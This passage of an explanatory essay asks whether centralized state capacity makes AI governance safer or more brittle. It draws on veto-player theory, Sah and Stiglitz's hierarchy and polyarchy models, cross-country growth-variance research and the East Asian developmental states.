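# Whether Centralized State Capacity Makes AI Governance Safer or More Brittle

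## What do state capacity and centralization mean, and how do they differ?

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions by gathering information, raising money, staffing competent agencies and enforcing rules. Centralization is the degree to which one body holds the power to decide, rather than sharing it among several branches, levels of government or agencies. Political scientists developed both ideas to explain taxes, wars and economic growth. Both now matter to AI governance, meaning the laws, agencies and agreements governments use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. In *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, McBride (2025) argues that success with AI takes a capable bureaucracy, a neglected ingredient, as well as computing power, energy, talent and capital. In one of McBride's scenarios, China builds the digital systems for most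 of the world's governments, and the outcome is more authoritarian but probably also very efficient.

The phrase "strong government" can mean either state capacity or centralization, and many arguments go wrong by confusing the two. Someone who admires how Singapore regulates may admire its civil servants or the absence of an opposition that could block them. The lessons for other countries differ, because a country can hire better engineers without abolishing the second chamber of its legislature.

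### Two kinds of power

The sociologist Michael Mann drew the basic distinction in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). "Despotic power" is the range of things a ruling elite can do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. "Infrastructural power" is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across the whole territory. Mann illustrates the difference with a Red Queen who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed if the victim is at hand, but who has trouble getting at people once they are out of her sight. The Chinese emperor in principle owned all of China, yet no state before about 1850 could assess and tax its subjects' income at source, as any modern democracy does. Mann called these democracies "despotically weak" but "infrastructurally strong".

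Mann sorts states into four types by how much they have of each power. Feudal kings had little of either and governed through magnates, clerics and towns. Imperial Rome had great despotic power but limited reach. Modern capitalist democracies have extensive reach but little despotic power, and Mann somewhat reluctantly calls them "bureaucratic". Authoritarian states such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union come closest to having both powers.

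Mann thinks despotic power and reach can affect each other. He suspects that the Nazi and Soviet states lost some reach because of their despotic power, since neither mobilized its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He makes this point in passing and does not test it, but it is an early hint that deciding alone can reduce a state's ability to act. He also sees a danger in greater reach, because a state that has it makes more binding rules and so becomes more likely to act despotically towards individuals and minorities.

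State capacity is close to infrastructural power. Despotic power, however, covers two kinds of freedom from other people. A ruler may not need anyone's agreement before acting, or there may be nobody who can do anything about the action afterwards.

### Who has to agree beforehand

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) introduced the term to compare countries that older labels such as "presidential" and "two-party" described poorly. Constitutions create some veto players, such as the president, House and Senate in the United States. Party politics creates others, such as the partners in a governing coalition. A British-style majority government has one veto player, as does a country with a single dominant party. Coalitions, presidential systems and federations have several.

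In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) works out the consequences using the winset of the status quo, the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the existing one. Suppose the law requires AI developers to run two safety tests on each new model. One chamber wants five tests, the other wants eight, and each prefers numbers closer to its ideal. The first chamber will accept three to seven tests and the second three to thirteen, so a law requiring three to seven can pass. If a president who wants one test must also agree, no number is better than two for all three, and the law stays at two until somebody's preferences change.

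The winset tends to shrink as veto players become more numerous, further apart and more internally cohesive. Tsebelis calls the result policy stability and declines to say whether it is good. In his example, many veto players keep budget deficits high in a country used to high ones, like Italy, and low in a country used to low ones, like Switzerland. By the same logic, divided government makes it hard to pass an AI law where none exists and just as hard to undo a sound one. The theory is usually read to mean that more veto players make commitments firmer and adaptation slower, but *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* points out that scholars mostly take this trade-off for granted.

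Where legislators can rarely agree, Tsebelis expects judges and bureaucrats, including regulators, to become more active and independent, since nobody can easily overrule them. Counting vetoes in the legislature therefore only partly shows who decides.

### Capacity and the freedom of agencies

In *What Is Governance?*, Fukuyama (2013) argues that his colleagues study the institutions that check power and neglect the ones that use it. He defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and deliver services, whether or not that government is democratic. He distinguishes capacity, meaning resources and professional staff, from bureaucratic autonomy, meaning how much an agency may decide for itself once politicians have given it a task. An agency has more autonomy when its instructions are fewer and broader.

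More autonomy helps up to a point and then hurts. Fukuyama's case of too little is Amtrak, the American passenger railway, which Congress obliges to serve thinly used rural routes and which therefore cannot run at a profit. His cases of too much are the armed forces of Germany before the First World War and Japan before the Second: highly competent services that took foreign policy away from the politicians. Where the best point lies depends on capacity, because discretion is safer with well-trained professionals than with corrupt appointees. (Peter Evans's "embedded autonomy", a bureaucracy close enough to industry to learn from it and independent enough not to serve it, is a related ideal.)

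Fukuyama's rough guess was that American agencies needed more discretion and Chinese ones less. A highly centralized state can still give its officials too much freedom, because centralization concerns who sets the goals, while bureaucratic autonomy concerns how tightly those people constrain the officials who carry the goals out.

A common complaint among scholars who replied to Fukuyama was that he focused too much on governments and ignored governance by private actors, according to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on measuring governance* (2013). The complaint has some merit for AI, since the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) do much of the safety testing themselves.

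### Measuring capacity

Nobody can observe capacity directly, so researchers infer it from its traces. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan’s Latent Dimensions*, combined 21 indicators for the years 1960 to 2015, among them tax revenue, the frequency of censuses, military spending and expert ratings of the civil service. Their statistical model treats each indicator as a noisy reading of a hidden score:

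x = c + λy + ε

Here y is the country's hidden capacity in a given year, x is the indicator, c is a constant, λ is how strongly the indicator moves with capacity, and ε is error. Hanson and Sigman began with three kinds of capacity in mind: extractive (raising revenue), coercive (keeping order) and administrative (running policy). They could not separate these in the data, and only a model with a single hidden score gave consistent results. That score has a correlation of 0.83 with the quality of a country's statistics, but only 0.03 with the number of police officers per head.

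Hanson and Sigman deliberately left despotic power out of their index, and Singapore's place among the 25 highest scores for 2015 suggests that they did not accidentally measure democracy instead. The index is old, however, and the copy that the University of Gothenburg's Quality of Government (QoG) Institute downloaded in November 2025 has no scores after 2015, according to the institute's *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*.

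Three of the 21 indicators come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project that asks experts to rate political institutions country by country. These three cover a state's ability to fund itself through taxes, its control of its territory and the impartiality of its officials. V-Dem's better-known ratings cover elections and limits on the executive, which concern accountability rather than capacity.

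The World Bank merges 35 sets of surveys and expert assessments into six governance scores for more than 200 economies, as Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*. The score that seems most relevant to AI, Regulatory Quality, records perceptions of how well a government makes rules "that promote private sector development", so a regulator that held back a dangerous product might lower its country's score. Jiang and colleagues present the indicators as a first signal of where to look, too coarse to diagnose a particular problem.

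Fukuyama wants capacity rated agency by agency, as researchers have done for more than 300 federal bodies in Brazil. In 2010 World Bank data put China at the 60th percentile for government effectiveness, and he asked what such a number could mean for a country whose economic management he thought close to miraculous and many of whose local governments had huge problems. Hanson and Sigman find that the kinds of capacity rise and fall together across countries, but this does not really resolve his objection, because a country with a high average can still have a hopeless agency.

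Governing AI depends on the capacity of the particular agency responsible. None of the 21 indicators measures whether a regulator can pay an engineer enough to leave a laboratory, or whether it has the computers to test a model and the legal right to inspect one. A state could collect taxes very well and run a census every ten years, yet employ nobody able to critically assess a developer's safety tests.

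### Placing six governments

Accountability is the power of courts, legislatures, voters, auditors or the press to make officials explain, correct or stop their actions. It differs from a veto mainly in timing, since a veto player acts before a decision and an auditor or court usually acts after it. An institution can be strong in one role and weak in the other. The British House of Commons seldom blocks a majority government, but its committees question ministers in public, and voters can remove the government.

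No index settles all three dimensions, so these placings are rough judgements:

| Government | Capacity | Centralization | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | High: a skilled career civil service | High: a city-state with one dominant party | Low to medium: regular elections, but the same party has governed since 1959 |
| China | High but uneven: strong national bodies, much weaker local ones | High: the Communist Party sets policy, though localities have room in applying it | Low: no court or voter can overrule the Party |
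| Sweden | High: very good at national delivery | Medium: a unitary state, but frequent coalitions and agencies at arm's length from ministers | High: competitive elections, courts and open public records |
| United Kingdom | High, though rankings disagree | High: a Commons majority can usually legislate alone | High: Parliament, press and courts, though judges cannot strike down an Act |
| United States | High but uneven: rich, expert agencies under many detailed rules | Low: president, House, Senate and fifty states | Medium and falling: courts and elections still work, but checks on the president have weakened |
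| European Union | Medium: skilled at writing rules, reliant on member states to carry out most of them | Low: the Council, the Parliament and usually the Commission must agree | Medium to high: a strong court and an elected Parliament, but voters cannot directly remove the Commission |

Some assessments of state capacity are firmer than others. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Blavatnik Index of Public Administration* ranks the United Kingdom sixth, and Sweden second for national delivery. The United Kingdom is only 21st in the 2026 Chandler Good Government Index, according to PR Newswire's *Global Governance Performance Hits Five-Year High, But Fiscal Pressures Remain* (2026). The Chandler index covers more, including a country's global influence, and the gap of fifteen places shows how much a ranking depends on what it measures. China was 41st in the 2025 edition, according to the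 Chandler Institute of Governance, while McBride calls its digital government "incredibly effective". They could both be right about different parts of the Chinese state.

The United States' position is changing the most. In the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), it loses its standing as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. Its score was 0.80 or higher before 2017 and fell to 0.57 in 2025. The Pew Research Center notes that V-Dem's measures of how far Congress and the courts constrain the president are at their lowest in more than a century. Elections explain little of the drop. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset*, the election ratings still refer to 2024, and the largest falls are in limits on the executive, the rule of law and the media. A weaker Congress is a less effective veto on the president,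 so the country is probably becoming more centralized in practice while its written constitution stays the same.

These dimensions can vary separately. Singapore ranked first and Sweden fifth in the 2025 Chandler index, though they make decisions and answer to the public in very different ways. Britain is about as centralized as Singapore and much more accountable. All six governments are capable by world standards, so comparing them is little help in judging what centralization does in a weak state.

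### What governing AI asks of a state

A state that governs AI has four tasks. It has to know which models developers are training, what their tests showed, and what went wrong after release. It has to decide on rules while the technology is still changing. It has to enforce those rules against companies that may be richer and better informed than the regulator, if necessary by ordering a model off the market. And it has to correct the rules when they turn out to be too lax, too strict, or aimed at the wrong danger.

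One way of governing AI is safer than another if it leads to less expected harm, which is the sum of the possible harms, each weighted by its probability. A system is more brittle the further its errors spread and the longer they last. A bad rule in force in fifty provinces for four years does damage over 200 province-years, compared with one province-year for a bad rule that a single province drops after a year. A system can be both safer and more brittle if it errs rarely enough. Whether a single decider errs less often than many depends on how their mistakes are related.

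Whether strong governments manage AI better is too broad a question to answer, so it is more useful to ask which dimension helps with which task. The dimensions overlap, but as a first guess, capacity helps with seeing and enforcing, centralization with deciding, and accountability with correcting. A free press and open courts also help a government see, because employees talk to reporters and lawsuits force companies to hand over documents. Correcting a rule is itself a decision, so the veto players who delayed a bad law can also delay its repeal. A government with a single veto player could repeal the same law in a week, if someone tells it the law is failing and it is willing to listen.

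## Why might central decisions prevent some errors and enlarge others?

Anyone who decides which AI systems may be sold can err by refusing a safe system or by approving a dangerous one. Adding a second reviewer usually makes one of these errors less common and the other more common. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) shows that which error it reduces depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree.

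In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another, and a single approval is enough. If each reviewer approves a certain kind of project with probability p, and they judge independently, then two reviewers approve it with these probabilities:

hierarchy: p²

polyarchy: 1 − (1 − p)²

Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of safe systems and 20% of dangerous ones. The last row of the table adds a committee of three that decides by majority.

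| Who must approve | Safe systems approved | Dangerous systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 20% |
| Both of two (hierarchy) | 64% | 4% |
| Either of two (polyarchy) | 96% | 36% |
| At least two of three (committee) | 90% | 10% |

The hierarchy stops nearly all the dangerous systems but also rejects more than a third of the safe ones, while the polyarchy approves nearly all the safe systems but also more than a third of the dangerous ones.

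To choose between a hierarchy and a polyarchy, a government has to guess how common dangerous systems are and how much harm they do. If ten of 100 systems are dangerous, the hierarchy keeps out about three more dangerous systems than the polyarchy, but also about 29 more safe ones. The hierarchy is then the better choice only if a dangerous system does more than nine times as much harm as a safe one does good. That much harm is plausible from a system that could help someone make a pathogen, but unlikely from a spelling checker.

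In the example above, the committee makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer, though it needs up to three reviews instead of one. The hierarchy beats the committee only if a dangerous system does more than 36 times as much harm as a safe one does good. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require when every evaluation costs something. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, concludes that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies are usually inefficient.

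All these figures hold only if reviewers err independently. Two agencies that both rely on the developer's own test report will tend to miss the same fault, so requiring a second approval mostly adds delay.

The word "hierarchy" is slightly misleading because it suggests centralization. A hierarchy has several reviewers who can each reject a proposal, as in a legislature with two chambers, while a ruler who decides alone is a single reviewer. A divided government is both a hierarchy and a polyarchy, and it acts as a hierarchy when it makes laws. If the House, the Senate and the president would each accept 80% of good AI laws and 20% of bad ones, about 51% of the good laws and fewer than 1% of the bad ones would pass.

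The same country is a polyarchy for a product that has to find a market, because without a national law, a developer refused by one state can try another. Suppose that five states license systems independently, that each approves 20% of dangerous ones, and that approval in any one state is enough to put a system online for everybody. A dangerous system then has a 67% chance of being approved by at least one state. A government with one chamber and one licensing office would admit 20% of dangerous systems, and it would pass 80% of good laws and 20% of bad ones. States can partly reduce the risk by forbidding sales to their own residents, but such bans are hard to enforce for software.

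### One rule or ten

The rules themselves can also be wrong. Suppose that ten jurisdictions could either each write their own rule for AI or all follow one rule written by a central government, and that any rule has a 20% chance of being wrong.

| | One central rule | Ten independent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of jurisdictions with a wrong rule | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that all ten have a wrong rule | 20% | About 1 in 10 million |
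| Chance that at least one has a wrong rule | 20% | 89% |

Some harms occur only where the rule is wrong. A badly regulated hiring tool, for example, might screen out qualified applicants in one state and nowhere else. If such harms simply add up, the expected damage is the same under one central rule as under separate state rules. But the central rule has a four-in-five chance of doing no damage and a one-in-five chance of doing damage everywhere.

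That gamble is worse if ten failures at once are more than ten times as bad as one. They may well be, because no jurisdiction would have a working rule for the others to copy or spare experts to lend. If damage grew with the square of the number of failing jurisdictions, the expected damage would be 20 units under the central rule and 5.6 under ten separate ones.

With a weakest-link risk, one failure anywhere harms everyone, as when a careless jurisdiction lets a developer release a model that can help build a biological weapon. Only the last row of the table then counts, and the central rule is much safer. To match it, each of the ten jurisdictions would need an error rate of about 2% instead of 20%. (How many AI risks work this way is a separate and disputed question.)

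The advantage shifts back to decentralized decisions when one success anywhere helps everyone. If ten governments each try to devise a reliable safety test that the others can adopt, at least one will almost certainly succeed, while a single attempt fails one time in five.

Real jurisdictions copy each other, so their errors are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all ten adopt the same model law and a 50% chance that each writes its own. The expected number of wrong rules is still two, but the chance that all ten are wrong rises from almost zero to 10%, and the chance that at least one is wrong falls from 89% to 55%. A decentralized country whose states copy each other heavily therefore has much of a centralized country's risk of making the same mistake everywhere, and it may have no central body that can correct the mistake in all states at once.

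A state benefits from its neighbour's independence if it waits to see how the neighbour's law works and copies it only if it works well. If it copies the bill before anyone has applied it, it inherits any flaws in the bill. States can also make the same mistake without copying, for instance if the same companies lobby all of them or if each relaxes its rules to attract the same laboratories.

### Who is likelier to get the rule right?

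So far the central government and each of the ten jurisdictions have had the same chance of error, which is unlikely to be true. An old argument for centralization is that a country can choose its decision-makers more carefully when it needs fewer of them. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) traces this argument through the examinations of imperial China and the British colonial civil service. It has some force for AI, because few people can assess a frontier model, so fifty state agencies would struggle to hire a good team each. If pooling talent cut the central government's error rate from 20% to 10%, the expected number of wrong rules would fall from two to one, but there would still be a 10% chance that all ten jurisdictions would have the wrong rule.

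Sah has two replies. First, once candidates understand a selection system, more of them pass because they paid for coaching. Second, selectors are slow to change what they look for, so they keep choosing people suited to past problems. A larger and more varied group of decision-makers is more likely to include someone with the ability that turns out to matter. This seems to apply to AI, where the expertise useful in a regulator has changed several times in ten years.

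In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek doubted that any group of experts could know enough to plan an economy, because much of the necessary knowledge exists only in pieces scattered among people who know their own circumstances. A planner's statistics leave most of it out, while market prices let people act on it without anyone collecting it. Similarly, the nurses on a ward know which warnings from an AI diagnostic tool everyone has learned to ignore, and a ministry probably doesn't.

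Hayek's argument is weaker when applied to developing frontier models. The people who know most about a model's dangers work for the company that built it, so giving power to provinces doesn't bring decisions any closer to that knowledge. Prices don't help much either, because a developer's customers don't pay for harm to bystanders. Hayek himself did not object to laws against poisonous substances.

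Wallace Oates, an economist who studied federal systems, argued in *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (1999) that local governments can fit policies to local needs and can try different ones when nobody knows which works. Such experimentation is usually called "laboratory federalism", after a 1932 opinion in which the American judge Louis Brandeis described the states as laboratories. But Oates thought states would tend to experiment too little, because a state that tries something new bears the whole loss if it fails, while every other state can use the result. Local experiments are also unsuitable when the harm can spread. If one state tried a lax rule on dangerous models, it would expose all the others to the risk. A central government can get some of the same variety by ordering trials in selected cities, as China often does.

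Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, saw an alternative to both a single centre and many separate units in "polycentric" systems, where several centres of decision are formally independent but take account of each other. Her research on police in American metropolitan areas found that policing was most efficient when many forces ran patrols and only a few organizations ran crime laboratories and radio communications. The equivalent for AI might be many local bodies monitoring how hospitals and employers use it, and one national laboratory testing frontier models. However, the best-known successes she studied were fisheries and irrigation systems, whose users could often see what their neighbours were doing, whereas competing AI developers on different continents mostly can't see each other's work.

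### Do outcomes vary more where fewer people decide?

Sah argues that a country with few decision-makers should have a more volatile record than one with many. He compares this to dividing a fortune among investment managers of differing ability. If the managers are chosen at random, the average return is the same with one or twenty, but results vary much more with one. Similarly, a country with few decision-makers may get a Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore to prosperity, or an Idi Amin, who ruined Uganda.

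Sah argued in 1991 that most developing countries had been highly centralized for four decades and that most of them had done badly. He was answering the many people who took the success of South Korea and Singapore as proof that development needs centralized authority. He also thought that one terrible ruler could push an economy so low that it could not easily recover, and that this was more likely in a more centralized country.

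Sah did not test this statistically, but others soon did. In *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, Almeida and Ferreira (2002) found that growth rates differ more among centralized countries than among less centralized ones, and vary more over time within each centralized country. Autocracies were more likely to be among both the best performers and the worst. Econlib's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth* reports that the variance of growth was 4.5 times larger in dictatorships than in democracies, which means the standard deviation was about twice as large.

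The economist Dani Rodrik had reached the same view in 2000, calling life under an authoritarian regime "a riskier gamble". He compared about 90 countries from 1960 to 1989. Long-run growth rates varied more among the autocracies, and a smaller gap remained after he adjusted for their lower incomes and levels of schooling. Annual growth also fluctuated more in autocracies. A move from complete autocracy to complete democracy was associated with a fall of 1.3 percentage points in the standard deviation of annual growth.

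Rodrik's most relevant result for AI is that after the economic shocks of the 1970s, growth fell further in countries whose executives were more independent of other institutions. Many people had assumed that a crisis calls for a strong executive with few constraints.

Economic growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, a pattern that *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (2025) lists among the most firmly established facts in research on regimes and growth. The Loop's *Playing the long game* describes the same pattern in data from more than 169 countries going back to the nineteenth century, with at least one failure like Zimbabwe or Venezuela for every success like China. It also warns that autocracies tend to exaggerate their growth, and that they rank among the fastest growers partly because they start out poorer. In contrast, *Institutions and economic volatility*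 (Ponczek and Mattos, 2009) finds that the more centralized former European colonies were no more volatile than the democratic ones after controlling for other factors.

It is less clear that the leaders themselves cause the spread. Comparing growth before and after every change of leader would prove little, because a bad economy can bring a leader down. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied 57 leaders who died in office of illness or accident between 1945 and 2000, because such deaths come at more or less random times. They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

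When leaders died, growth shifted by more than chance would explain. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, or 2.1 points in an autocracy. They detected no effect when democratic leaders died. The effect was strongest for autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. China's growth rose from 1.7% a year under Mao to 5.9% after him, but the average change across all 57 deaths was almost exactly zero. Some countries had lost a good leader and others a bad one, much as Sah's argument implies.

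*Shrinking dictators* (Easterly and Pennings, 2017) reports that the result reversed when other economists repeated the analysis with the next version of the same growth data, so that democratic leaders mattered and autocrats did not. *Is Newer Better?* (Johnson, Larson and colleagues, 2009) had already found that growth studies based on annual figures are generally sensitive to such revisions. The original sample also included only 22 democratic leaders, so the analysis could have missed a real effect among them.

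Easterly and Pennings then estimated how much individual leaders contributed to growth, using a method that education researchers developed to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. Leaders' average growth rates had a standard deviation about 1.5 times as large among autocrats as among democrats. Much of that difference came from short-run noise and lasting features of the countries. In one version of the data, the quality of leaders varied by about one percentage point of growth in both autocracies and democracies. In another, it varied by 1.5 points among autocrats and one point among democrats.

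The wider spread of outcomes is well supported, but the explanation that individual rulers cause it is shaky. If the spread comes mainly from poverty or unstable export prices, a rich country could remove a few veto players to concentrate authority over AI without becoming much more volatile, but not if the spread comes from unchecked decisions.

### Do more centralized countries do worse on average?

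Sah's model does not cover averages, which matter to a government choosing how to regulate AI. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors, gives the best-known estimate, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. It compares each country's income before and after it became a democracy or stopped being one, and adjusts for the tendency of regimes to fall during slumps. It estimates that becoming a democracy raised income per head by about 20% in the long run. Other economists dispute this, particularly for the years since 2000, when China and several other autocracies grew quickly.

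Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, repeated the analysis with eight definitions of autocracy. Under five of them, becoming an autocracy clearly lowered GDP, by 0.5% to 0.8% in the first year. They then divided the autocracies into personalist ones, where an individual or a small elite holds power, and institutionalized ones, where a ruling party or other body restrains the leader. Average annual growth from 1961 to 2010 was 2.4% in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. A country that grows one percentage point faster each year for fifty years ends up 64% richer than it otherwise would have been.

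Their regressions are less consistent than those averages, with only two of six measures of personalist rule showing a clear penalty. One of the two is based on veto players. Autocracies with hardly any had about 0.9% less GDP in the first year than those with more. Regimes that were personalist by this measure also collected less tax and scored lower on Hanson and Sigman's index of state capacity, which fits Mann's suspicion that a ruler who decides alone can end up less able to act.

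Blattman and colleagues offer several reasons why unchecked rulers might choose badly. Subordinates hide bad news, rulers prefer loyal staff to competent ones, and, as Ostrom argued, a system with one centre of decision-making may adapt less easily than one with several. An AI regulator that reports to one powerful person could have the first two problems even in a democracy.

Both kinds of autocracy had much more variable growth than the democracies, although the institutionalized autocracies' average growth was almost as good. A party that restrains its leader may therefore avoid most of the loss in average growth and still leave the country more exposed to large errors. Partial democratization could also hurt the economy. *The Political U* (2026) hypothesizes that hybrid regimes, which combine elections with authoritarian control, do worse economically than either democracies or full autocracies.

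Nearly all of this research compares democracies with autocracies, which have fewer veto players and weaker accountability, so the comparison mixes the effects of the two. A simple split between democracy and autocracy also puts centralized Britain in the same group as the United States. The research is therefore better evidence about unaccountable central power than about central power in general. Economic growth is also the result of many decisions, while a rule on frontier models is a single decision, so errors have less chance to cancel out.

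### Evidence closer to regulation

The COVID-19 pandemic is a closer comparison, since governments everywhere had to limit the same fast-moving danger. In a 2022 study in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared infection and death rates in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021, adjusting for influences such as the age of the population. The standard scores for pandemic preparedness, on which the United States had ranked first in 2019, had no meaningful relationship with either rate.

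Trust had a much clearer link with infection rates. Rates were lower where more people trusted their government, and lower trust in other people was even more strongly associated with higher rates. If these associations were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust would have cut infections worldwide by about 13% for trust in government and 40% for trust in other people. The researchers could not show causation, and countries with high trust differ from others in many ways. Still, the findings are a reason not to treat a government's plans and laboratories as proof that it will cope. A health ministry also needs people to follow its advice, and an AI regulator needs engineers and users to report problems.

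There is little comparable evidence for AI itself. In *Destined for Balance?*, Sun and Chen (2025) studied why some countries centralize AI governance more than others. They scored the United States, China, Germany, France, Singapore, India, Brazil and Russia from 0 (fully centralized) to 1 (fully decentralized) and looked for combinations of conditions that went with high or low scores. Rich countries with strong AI research tended to be decentralized, though under a stricter test this held only when ethical risk was also high. Countries with weak research tended to be centralized, perhaps because their governments want to pool scarce resources.

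This explains which approach countries choose, but it does not show which works better, because Sun and Chen did not measure how well any country limited harm from AI. Their decentralization scores also need careful reading. Russia scores 0.02 and Singapore 0.18, as one might expect, but China scores 0.97, higher than the United States at 0.88. The index counts factors such as local AI policies, open models and developer communities, all of which China has in large numbers. It does not record whether the national government can overrule a province, as China's can.

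## How did the East Asian developmental states steer technology?

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all went from making textiles to making steel, ships and electronics within a few decades of the Second World War, and officials in all three chose which industries to promote. Political scientists call them developmental states because they steered industrial growth through a skilled bureaucracy and selective support for firms. Like AI regulators today, their officials knew far less about the technology than the companies did.

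### How the steering worked

The Japanese economy grew 55-fold between 1946 and 1976. In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), the political scientist Chalmers Johnson gave much of the credit to the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). He questioned the popular explanation that the Japanese have a cultural talent for cooperation, because they had failed to cooperate for almost half of the fifty years he studied, and the government had sometimes arranged the cooperation that did occur.

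Johnson called MITI a "pilot" agency. It recruited top graduates through a hard examination, and its responsibilities were broad enough for it to plan for industry as a whole. Parliament rarely interfered. In roughly the first two decades after 1955, it amended the government's budget only once, slightly cutting defence spending in 1972. MITI therefore had the professional staff that Fukuyama counts as capacity and very few veto players to satisfy.

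The Japanese government influenced companies mainly through credit. In 1972 Japanese companies owned about 16% of their capital, compared with about 52% in the United States, and large firms borrowed most of the rest from banks. Those banks depended on the Bank of Japan, which the Ministry of Finance effectively ran. A company that wanted to build a steelworks needed a loan, so officials could influence its plans without owning it or giving it orders. Johnson thought this worked much better than the direct control the government had tried during the Pacific War.

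Companies could still refuse to follow the government's plans. In the early 1960s MITI wanted fewer car makers, but Honda, which then made motorcycles, started making cars anyway. If MITI had been strong enough to stop Honda, Japan would probably have been worse off.

South Korea's government had more power over credit because it controlled the banks for about two decades, according to *Engineering Economy* (2026). It lent to manufacturers at below-market rates. It put very high tariffs on imported consumer goods, which let Korean firms charge more at home and reinvest the profits. It set very low tariffs on the machinery those firms needed from abroad.

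Many governments have given firms cheap loans and protection and gained little. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), the economist Alice Amsden argued that South Korea did better because its government required firms to meet performance targets in return, most often for exports. President Park Chung-hee reviewed export figures with ministers and businessmen every month, and firms that did badly could lose access to credit. When the car maker Shinjin failed in the 1970s, the government, acting as its banker, transferred its holdings to Daewoo.

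That threat was credible because the government usually had another firm to turn to. *From catch-up to frontier* (2024) describes how the government gave loans and favourable rules to several conglomerates in the same market, so they competed hard even while they all received help. If it had backed a single national champion, cutting off support would have meant giving up the industry.

Taiwan had more small firms and relied less on credit. Political economist Robert Wade's *Governing the Market* (1990) describes a government that ran state-owned companies in industries such as steel and petrochemicals, paid for public research laboratories, and controlled imports. When a manufacturer wanted to import a material, officials could refer it to a Taiwanese supplier instead, but they expected the supplier to come close to the world price and quality. Officials therefore had an outside standard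 for judging even firms that exported nothing. Wade also distinguished between leading the market, when officials got firms to do something they would not otherwise have done, and following it, when officials helped with plans the firms already had. A government that mostly follows can look very wise for choices that firms made.

Steering of this kind required what Peter Evans's 1995 book called "embedded autonomy", in which the state's closeness to industry and its independence from it depend on each other. Officials with no ties to industry have to plan from statistics, which Hayek saw as a weakness of all central planning. Officials with close ties but no professional career to protect tend to sell favours. Evans's extreme case was Zaire under Mobutu, where the state lived off its population. He thought South Korea's officials had both the ties and the careers, while in Brazil and India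 only those in some agencies did.

### Does a professional bureaucracy make a country grow?

The German sociologist Max Weber argued a century ago that capitalism needs officials who are hired on merit and can expect a long, predictable career. Evans and Rauch (1999) tested this idea on 35 developing countries in *Bureaucracy and Growth*. They asked 126 experts to describe each country's main economic agencies between 1970 and 1990, and turned the answers into a ten-item scale. The items included the share of senior officials who had passed an examination, how long they stayed, how high they could rise, and how their pay compared with that of private managers. Evans and Rauch did not ask how good the officials were, because experts who knew a country had grown quickly might have been inclined to praise its officials.

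Kenya scored lowest, with 1, and Singapore highest, with 13.5. South Korea scored 13 and Taiwan 12. The scores had a correlation of 0.67 with economic growth, and the link remained after Evans and Rauch adjusted for income and schooling in 1965:

G = −44.54 − 0.02Y + 15.77S + 16.05W

G is the percentage growth in income per head from 1970 to 1990, Y is income per head in 1965, S is average years of schooling in 1965, and W is the bureaucracy score. Moving from India's score of 10 to South Korea's 13 goes with an extra 48 percentage points of growth over the two decades. That is a large difference, though South Korea's income per head grew by more than 200% in that time.

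The result depends heavily on a few countries. When Evans and Rauch added a variable for the four East Asian "tigers" (Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan), the standardized effect of bureaucracy fell from 0.615 to 0.247. It was no longer statistically significant when they also added a variable for Latin America or for sub-Saharan Africa. They reply that the "East Asian effect" may consist of good bureaucracy. They may be right, but four countries are too few to separate bureaucracy from everything else those countries had in common. Pakistan scored 11 for bureaucracy, the same as Hong Kong, and grew far more slowly.

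Teorell, Cornell and Knutsen later returned to the question with data going back to 1789 for some countries. They concluded that the earlier comparisons had vastly overstated the link between this kind of bureaucracy and growth. They didn't rule out an effect, but thought any effect may be short-term and stronger in recent decades.

Even at face value, the 1999 result is about state capacity. Evans and Rauch didn't measure who held the power to decide or whether the agencies steered industry. Hong Kong's colonial government famously declined to steer industry, and its economy grew about as fast as those of the other tigers. Evans and Rauch note that their own argument requires only minimal competence from officials, while Amsden's claim that officials can discipline firms requires much more.

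### Did the chosen industries do well?

*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025), the most careful study of the steering itself, covers South Korea's heavy and chemical industry drive of 1973 to 1979. Park's government picked steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. It did so largely for military reasons, since President Nixon had announced that America's Asian allies would have to provide more of their own defence, and South Korea had little capacity to make weapons. Foreign lenders were sceptical. In 1969 the World Bank had helped to block an early steel mill because it thought the country had no comparative advantage in steel.

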